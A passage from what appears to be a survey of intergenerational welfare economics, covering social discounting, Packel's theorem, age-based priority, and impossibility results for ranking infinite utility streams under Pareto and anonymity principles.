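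To see why tastes matter, suppose Ann's family cares only about roads and Ben's only about forests. Ben values next period's forests at 0.9 times this period's, and his child gives next period's forests some additional weight. Ann's family gives forests no weight that could offset this. The planner's discount factor for forests must therefore be above 0.9, and since she has only one factor, she must use it for roads too.

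Feng and Ke conclude that the theorem supports a near-zero discount rate, but it does so only if somebody is almost perfectly patient. If the most patient person has a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem allows a planner to use 0.91. The cutoff is also a weak basis for choosing a rate because it is very sensitive to small differences between people's tastes. In the example with Ann and Ben, a tiny difference between their tastes would raise the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9.

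When there are infinitely many periods, the planner has to be as patient as the most patient person, even if everyone has the same tastes. If she were less patient than Ben, his concern for very distant periods would eventually outweigh hers, however little weight she gave him.

The new principle also gives people alive today very little protection. The planner can adopt a plan that harms all of them as long as one person in a later generation gains. The principle applies only if the same people will exist whatever the planner does. Otherwise, she would have to decide whose agreement she needs.

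### Packel's theorem

If tastes can change from one generation to the next, the Pareto principle and stationarity can conflict even when later generations have a say. Bossert and Suzumura (2010), in *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*, trace the problem to 1978 work by John Ferejohn and Talbot Page. Ferejohn and Page looked for a rule that would rank plans for infinitely many generations, whatever those generations' preferences were. They showed that any rule satisfying stationarity and the conditions of Arrow's theorem would make the first generation a dictator, but they did not know whether such a rule existed.

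In 1980 Edward Packel proved that no rule that ranks every pair of plans can satisfy both weak Pareto and stationarity for all possible preferences. Stationarity here means that if two plans start in the same way, removing the first step from both doesn't change how they compare. Bossert and Suzumura show that the theorem also applies to rules that leave some plans unranked.

The proof needs only three plans. Suppose each generation builds either a library (L) or a stadium (S). Odd-numbered generations prefer a library in their own period, and even-numbered generations prefer a stadium. If two plans give the first generation the same building, that generation prefers the plan that gives the third generation a library.

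| Plan | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | And so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | L | S | L | S | L, S, … |
| B | S | L | S | L | S, L, … |
| C | S | S | L | S | L, S, … |

1. Everyone prefers C to B. The first generation gets a stadium in both, but the third gets a library only in C. Every later generation gets the building it wants in C and the other one in B. By weak Pareto, C is better than B.
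2. Both plans start with a stadium. Removing it turns C into B, and B into A. By stationarity, B is better than A.
3. But everyone gets the building they want in A and the other one in B, so by weak Pareto, A is better than B.

The last two steps contradict each other directly. The proof never assumes transitivity, so we can't avoid the theorem by accepting cycles.

Bossert and Suzumura blame this version of stationarity. Removing the first stadium moves every later building one generation earlier, so the rule applies the first generation's tastes to a building meant for the second. They suggest removing the first generation's preferences along with its building. This avoids the contradiction if each generation cares only about its own period. But together with some standard conditions, it leads to a rule that is consistent but hardly fair to later generations, because the first generation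 decides everything, the second decides only when the first is indifferent, and so on.

### Young and old at the same time

Generations usually overlap, so the rate at which a planner discounts later generations also affects how the planner treats people of different ages today. *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate* (Eden, 2023) shows that caring more about future generations generally means caring less about the elderly.

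Suppose Ann is old today, while Beth is young today and will be old next period. Everyone consumes the same amount at every age, and we are deciding who should get one extra unit. A planner might want to treat people equally in two ways:

- Age shouldn't matter, so a unit for Ann today is as good as a unit for Beth today.
- Date of birth shouldn't matter, so a unit for Ann when she is old is as good as a unit for Beth when she is old.

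It follows that a unit for Beth today is as good as a unit for her next period, so the planner would rather give Beth 1.1 units next period than 1 unit now. But if Beth discounts her own future at more than 10 per cent, she prefers the 1 unit now. Nobody else is affected, so the planner's choice violates the Pareto principle. To satisfy the principle, the planner has to give up one of the two forms of equality.

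In Eden's model, people discount their own future consumption and a planner adds up their lifetime utilities. Eden assumes that people discount at 4 per cent a year and that utility is the logarithm of consumption. If the planner gives all generations equal weight, 80-year-olds should consume only about a tenth as much as 20-year-olds. If the planner also discounts later generations at 4 per cent a year, the two age groups should consume the same amount.

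The planner favours the young because people who discount their own future get more lifetime utility from consuming early. This effect shrinks if extra consumption loses its value much more quickly than the logarithm implies, in which case 80-year-olds might get 79 per cent as much as 20-year-olds. It disappears if people don't discount their own future at all, since equal weight on generations then leads to equal consumption at every age.

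This affects the earlier argument that a Pareto principle for lifetime well-being rules out discounting by date of birth. Anyone who accepts that argument and measures lifetime well-being by people's own discounted preferences must accept large differences in consumption between age groups. These differences are less unfair than they sound for people born from now on, since each of them will have plenty when young and less when old. But people who are already 80 would lose consumption without having consumed more when young.

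Eden also derives a result that doesn't assume a particular form of utility. It requires that people can save at market interest rates and that the planner respects how they spread consumption over their lives. If the market rate is 6 per cent and the planner discounts future consumption at 1.5 per cent, her formula implies that $100 for an 80-year-old is worth no more than about $7.40 for a 20-year-old.

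In Eden's model, everyone born in the same year has the same consumption. Buhai (2026), in *When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?*, a working paper first circulated in June 2026, shows that the conclusion becomes less clear when people of the same age differ in wealth, earnings or health. In this example, an old person could be compared with either of two young people:

| Person | Social value of one more unit | Value of the unit to the person | Social value divided by personal value |
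|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| First young person | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Second young person | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The social value of a unit is highest for the first young person, lower for the old person, and lowest for the second young person. This order is reversed in the last column, which measures how much priority the planner gives each person after adjusting for how much they value the unit. Saying that a planner "favours the young" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify which people we are comparing and in what unit.

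Comparisons between particular people must also be consistent. If the planner gives Ann 1.2 times as much priority as Ben, and Ben 1.2 times as much as Cara, she must give Ann 1.44 times as much as Cara. Buhai proves that a set of such ratios is coherent exactly when they multiply to one around every chain that returns to the person it started with, which rules out cycles of priority. But if no chain of comparisons connects two groups of people, nothing determines how much priority one group has relative to the other.

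In a model with realistic earnings and savings, Buhai compares people aged 25 to 34 with people aged 45 to 54. Every comparison between individuals favours the younger person. Yet the overall ranking favours the older group under one way of setting the scale between unconnected parts of the population, and the younger group if we look only at the largest connected part. The difference is less than 1 per cent in both cases. If we leave the scale open, either age group could rank higher by any amount.

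## Infinitely many generations

Strong Pareto and anonymity are consistent when the number of people is finite. If there are infinitely many generations, they can contradict each other even when the same people exist in every state. Compare these two utility streams, which give one level of well-being for each generation:

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
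| Stream x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| Stream y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |

Generation 2 is better off in y than in x and everyone else is equally well off, so Strong Pareto ranks y above x. But we can also turn x into y by rearranging the levels. Generation 2 gets the 1 from generation 3, generation 3 gets the 1 from generation 5, generation 5 gets the 1 from generation 7, and so on. Generation 4 gets the 0 from generation 2, generation 6 gets the 0 from generation 4, and so on. Full anonymity, which lets any number of generations change places, therefore ranks the two streams as equally good.

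This contradiction doesn't depend on transitivity or even acyclicity, because no stream can be both better than another and equally good. So even someone who accepts cycles has to give up one of the two principles. The problem can't arise in a finite list, because rearranging the list leaves the total unchanged, while a Pareto improvement raises it.

Switching to weak Pareto, which applies only when every generation is better off, doesn't always help. Suppose there is one generation at each of the well-being levels …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …, and each moves up to the next level. Every generation is better off, yet there is still exactly one generation at each level.

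Marcus Pivato and Marc Fleurbaey's 2024 survey, *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, attributes most impossibility results in this field to the tension between the Pareto principle and anonymity or aversion to inequality. Most of the positive results it covers weaken one of these principles or leave some streams unranked.

### Swapping only finitely many generations

The usual response is to weaken anonymity to finite anonymity, which allows only finitely many generations to change places. Finite anonymity doesn't imply that x and y are equally good, because turning one into the other moves infinitely many generations.

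Finite anonymity is compatible with Strong Pareto. For example, a version of Suppes dominance that allows only finitely many swaps satisfies both, though it leaves most pairs of streams unranked.

In 1980 the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that some complete and transitive ranking also satisfies both principles. But every such ranking has serious drawbacks.

### What a complete ranking gives up

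Peter Diamond had already found one of these drawbacks in 1965. He showed that a complete, transitive ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto and finite anonymity can't be continuous, as Zame explains in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007). Continuity here means that if every stream in a sequence is at least as good as some stream z, and the sequence approaches a limit, then the limit is also at least as good as z. The sequence approaches the limit if the largest gap any generation has between the stream and the limit shrinks to zero along the sequence.

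When streams are ranked by total well-being, the ranking can reverse in the limit. If the first n generations have 1/n each and all later ones have nothing, the total is 1 for every n, so the stream is better than (1/2, 0, 0, …). But as n increases, the stream approaches one of all zeros, which is worse than (1/2, 0, 0, …).

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical welfare function can satisfy both principles, whether or not it is continuous. According to *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020), this is true even if there are only two possible levels of well-being. With levels 0 and 1, we can prove it like this:

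1. List the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, and match each generation with one of them.
2. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let A(r) be the stream in which generations with fractions below r have 1 and the rest have 0. Let B(r) be the same, except that one more generation has 1.
3. By Strong Pareto, a welfare function must give B(r) a higher number than A(r), so there is a gap between their numbers.
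4. Take a larger real number, s. In A(s), infinitely many generations that had 0 in A(r) have 1, while B(r) raises only one of them. After at most one swap, A(s) is a Pareto improvement on B(r), so it must have a higher number. The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r.
5. Every real number between 0 and 1 now has its own separate gap, and each gap contains a fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, which is a contradiction.

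A weaker Pareto principle can make a numerical function possible. If well-being comes only in whole numbers from zero upwards, a function that assigns each stream its lowest level satisfies weak Pareto and even full anonymity, but it ignores gains to everyone except the worst off. Economists have therefore looked for principles in between. A principle that counts every change in which infinitely many generations gain and none loses as an improvement is still too strong for a numerical function. But if there are finitely many levels of well-being, an explicit formula satisfies a principle that applies when, roughly, the gainers remain a substantial share of all generations. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) continues this search.

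### Rankings that nobody can describe

A planner can't use Svensson's proof to rank any particular pair of streams that Suppes dominance leaves open. The proof relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that infinitely many choices have been made without giving a rule for making them. Zame and the economist Luc Lauwers showed that this reliance is unavoidable.

Zame proved that the set of pairs in which the first stream is at least as good as the second can't be measurable, so if we drew two streams at random, the probability that the first was at least as good would be undefined. We can neither prove nor disprove that such a ranking exists from the axioms that economists normally use, which include only a weak form of the axiom of choice. Even with the full axiom, nobody can define a particular ranking and prove that it satisfies both principles.

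Lauwers (2009) reached a similar conclusion by another method in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*. An infinite series of dates, such as 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, divides time into blocks. One stream gives 1 to the generations in odd-numbered blocks, and the other gives 1 to those in even-numbered blocks. A complete ranking must settle whether the second stream is better. If it is, removing the first date turns the second stream into the first and reverses the answer. Lauwers shows that removing suitable dates can reverse either answer, so no infinite series of dates gives the same answer for every infinite series within it. Mathematicians call the collection of series for which the second stream is better non-Ramsey, and the existence of such a collection also depends on the axiom of choice. Lauwers compares Svensson's result to learning that a treasure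 exists but that nobody will ever find out where.

Zame also claimed that rankings that satisfy finite anonymity must leave almost all pairs of streams tied or unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, disproved this by slightly changing Svensson's argument to produce a ranking with almost no ties. The mistake doesn't affect Zame's other theorems. The obstacle to using a complete ranking is therefore that nobody can say what it would recommend, not that it would have too many ties.

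### Comparing running totals

Economists therefore often use incomplete rankings that they can state explicitly. Two well-known ones date from the 1960s and compare the total well-being of the first T generations as T increases:

- Overtaking: one stream is better than another if, from some generation onwards, its running total is always higher. The streams are equally good if, from some generation onwards, their totals are always equal.
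- Catching up: one stream is at least as good as another if, from some generation onwards, its running total is never lower.

| First stream | Second stream | Lead of the first stream | Overtaking | Catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 10, 10, … | 10, 9, 9, 9, … | −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, … | First is better | First is better |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | Unranked | First is better |
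| 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, … | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, … | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, … | Unranked | Unranked |

In the first pair, the first generation gives up 5 units so that every later generation can have 1 more. Strong Pareto doesn't rank these streams, but both criteria favour the one with the sacrifice, because its running total is higher from generation 7 onwards. In the last pair, the higher running total keeps switching from one stream to the other, so neither criterion ranks them.

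Comparing policies by running totals makes the result depend on the order in which people live. Suppose that in every three generations, two would be one unit better off under policy A and one would be one unit better off under policy B. A's lead then grows without limit. But both groups are infinite, so we could reorder the same people so that each person better off under A is followed by two better off under B. B's lead would then grow without limit, though each person's welfare under each policy would be unchanged. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, object that a person's position in time should not affect an impartial ranking. They add that if infinitely many people can live in one generation, there is no natural order in which to count them.

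### Ignoring the order of generations

Goodman and Lederman replace finite anonymity with permutation invariance, which requires that rearranging two streams in the same way doesn't change how they compare. This is much like the weak anonymity in Sakamoto's theorem about vetoes. It is compatible with Strong Pareto, but not if the ranking is also complete and transitive. They credit the result to the philosopher Amanda Askell, and it needs only three streams:

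| Stream | Levels |
|---|---|
| Odd | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … |
| Even | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … |
| Odd without the first | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … |

1. If Odd were better than Even, swapping each odd generation with the next even one in both streams would make Even better than Odd. The same goes the other way round, so a complete ranking must make them equally good.
2. By Strong Pareto, Odd is better than Odd without the first. By transitivity, Even is better than it too.
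3. But a rearrangement that leaves generation 1 alone can exchange Even and Odd without the first. So Odd without the first must also be better than Even, which is a contradiction.

The first two streams must therefore be unranked. Goodman and Lederman then find the ranking that compares the most pairs. They add the condition that if one stream is at least as good as another, it stays so when we average both with the same third stream. When each stream contains only finitely many different levels, one stream is at least as good as another in their ranking if only finitely many people are worse off in it and the gains are at least as large as the losses. No transitive ranking that satisfies their three conditions compares any pair that theirs leaves unranked.

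This ranking still places the 5-unit sacrifice above the alternative, since only one generation loses. But it does not rank two streams if infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose, even if, at every date, a million people gain for each one who loses. Goodman and Lederman acknowledge that the averaging condition also excludes some egalitarian views.

### Which infinite rearrangements are safe?

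We can extend finite anonymity to some infinite rearrangements without ignoring order altogether. *Extended anonymity and Paretian relations on infinite utility streams* (Adachi, Cato and Kamaga, 2010) identifies which of these rearrangements are compatible with Strong Pareto, depending on how consistent the ranking has to be.

The basic requirement is that each rearrangement be cyclic, meaning that if we repeat it, every level returns to its original generation after finitely many steps. The rearrangement that turned x into y isn't cyclic, because the level that starts with generation 7 moves to generation 5, then to 3, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and never returns.

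A cyclic rearrangement can't produce a Pareto improvement, for the same reason that Pareto improvements can't form a cycle in a fixed group. If it did, repeating it would never make any generation worse off, so a generation that gained would keep its gain. But repeating the rearrangement eventually returns each generation to its original level.

Each cyclic rearrangement is therefore safe by itself, but two of them can cause trouble together:

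1. Start with (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …).
2. Swap generation 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6, and so on. The result is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …).
3. Now swap generation 2 with 3, 4 with 5, 6 with 7, and so on. The result is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …).

If both rearrangements leave a stream equally good, the first stream is as good as the second and the second is as good as the third. But Strong Pareto ranks the first above the third. Only one of these three comparisons is strict, so the ranking can still be acyclic, but it is neither transitive nor Suzumura-consistent.

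| Permitted rearrangements | How consistent a ranking can be with Strong Pareto |
|---|---|
| All | The principles contradict each other on a single pair |
| All cyclic ones | Acyclic, but not Suzumura-consistent |
| Shuffles within consecutive blocks of any finite lengths | Acyclic, but not Suzumura-consistent |
| Shuffles within consecutive blocks of one fixed length | Transitive |
| Finite swaps | Transitive |

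Shuffles within blocks of a fixed length are a natural addition. They make (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) equally good, which seems right, although permutation invariance and Strong Pareto leave them unranked. The block length can differ from one rearrangement to another. Adachi and colleagues also show how to add certain rearrangements whose blocks keep growing. But Lauwers has shown that nobody can explicitly construct the largest set of rearrangements compatible with a transitive ranking.

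### Treating the future as a very large population

In *Intergenerational equity and sustainability*, Khan and Stinchcombe (2023) start from finite populations and let them grow. They treat a group as negligible if its share of the population shrinks to zero, and they don't count a gain to a negligible group as a Pareto improvement. Raising generation 2 from 0 to 1 in (1, 0, 1, 0, …) then makes no difference, so the original conflict disappears.

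A negligible group can be infinite. For example, generations 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on make up 10 per cent of the first hundred generations but only 0.1 per cent of the first million. Gains that shrink towards zero don't count either. If the first generation gains 1 unit, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, everyone is better off, but for any given amount, only a negligible group gains more than that. So Khan and Stinchcombe's solution gives up even weak Pareto as economists ordinarily define it.

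They admit another drawback. Suppose every generation's well-being is between 4 and 7. Adding a million generations before the others doesn't change the value of the stream, whether the added generations are at 0 or at 9. They acknowledge that this could make people very uncomfortable, especially members of those early generations. The result is particularly awkward for a theory meant to guide policy, since the people choosing a policy always belong to an early generation.

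In return, Khan and Stinchcombe get closer to full anonymity, because swapping large numbers of early and late generations doesn't affect their ranking. A discount factor close to 1 doesn't guarantee this. With a factor of 0.99 and 2,000 generations, the first thousand get more than 99.99 per cent of the total weight. If the number of generations grows fast enough as the factor approaches 1, the first half still gets nearly all the weight. Khan and Stinchcombe therefore give all generations equal weight in each finite population before taking the limit. They find that when a policy could cause irreversible harm to later generations, only sustainable policies are optimal.

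The approach resembles ranking streams by their long-run average. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) examines that ranking using finite anonymity and a separate anonymity condition for streams that repeat. The average is 1/2 in both x and y, so the gain to generation 2 doesn't affect this ranking either.

### When the number of people can vary

So far each generation has had a single level of well-being. Kamaga's *Infinite-horizon critical-level leximin principles* (2017) lets generations differ in size and people within a generation differ in well-being. Kamaga compares populations by leximin, which ranks them by their worst-off members, then by their second-worst-off if those tie, and so on. If one population is smaller, he first adds imaginary people at the critical level until the sizes match. To compare endless streams, he applies the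 overtaking or catching-up method to everyone in the first T generations.

Suppose the critical level is 2, and compare a stream with one person at 100 in every generation with these alternatives:

| People in each generation of the alternative | Lowest level in the first stream after adding imaginary people | Lowest level in the alternative | Better stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand at 1 | 2 | 1 | First |
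| Two at 3 | 2 | 3 | Alternative |

The first row shows how a positive critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion, since no number of people at level 1 could make the alternative better. Kamaga shows that it also avoids the very sadistic conclusion. But, like critical-level utilitarianism, it treats some lives worth living as making a stream worse, and it implies the weak repugnant conclusion in Sakamoto's sense. The second row is an extreme case in which two people at level 3 in each generation are enough to outweigh one at 100 under leximin, while critical-level utilitarianism would require at least 99.

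Kamaga ignores who the people in each generation are, so the non-identity effect causes no difficulty, and his rankings are transitive. As before, nobody can explicitly describe a complete version of these rankings. His method also doesn't automatically extend to theories such as average utilitarianism, in which people unaffected by a choice can change the ranking.

### Does this matter if the future is finite?

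Humanity will presumably die out one day. Khan and Stinchcombe quote a calculation by Asheim that assumes 500 million more years of habitable conditions on Earth, a stable population of 10 billion and an average life of 73 years. On those assumptions, there would be about 7 million future people for each person alive now, which Asheim rounds up to 10 million. That number is finite, and for any finite number of people, ranking by total well-being avoids all the problems that Diamond, Basu and Mitra, Zame and Lauwers found.

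One reply is that we don't know when history will end, and a principle for the distant future shouldn't depend on guessing the date. Overtaking tests whether a ranking depends on that date. If one stream overtakes another, it has the higher total whenever history ends, as long as the end comes late enough. In the pair that neither criterion ranks, the better stream depends on exactly which generation is the last.

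But a finite model also shows how much this matters. In that pair, the totals never differ by more than one unit, so a planner who picked the wrong stream would lose almost nothing. In the infinite model, the streams are only unranked. The infinite model can also leave out a large difference. If a policy benefits a million people for each one it harms by the same amount, it is an enormous improvement in a long finite future, but Goodman and Lederman's ranking can't compare it with doing nothing.

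The reply therefore helps identify principles that depend on an arbitrary end date, but it doesn't make the impossibility theorems objections to treating a finite number of generations equally. The proof that no welfare function exists requires a different stream for every real number between 0 and 1, whereas a finite number of generations with two levels of well-being allows only finitely many streams. Diamond's problem does have a practical counterpart, because a loss too small for anyone to notice can outweigh a large gain to one generation if enough generations suffer it. A planner who gives even a small probability to an endless future must also compare endless streams as well as finite ones.
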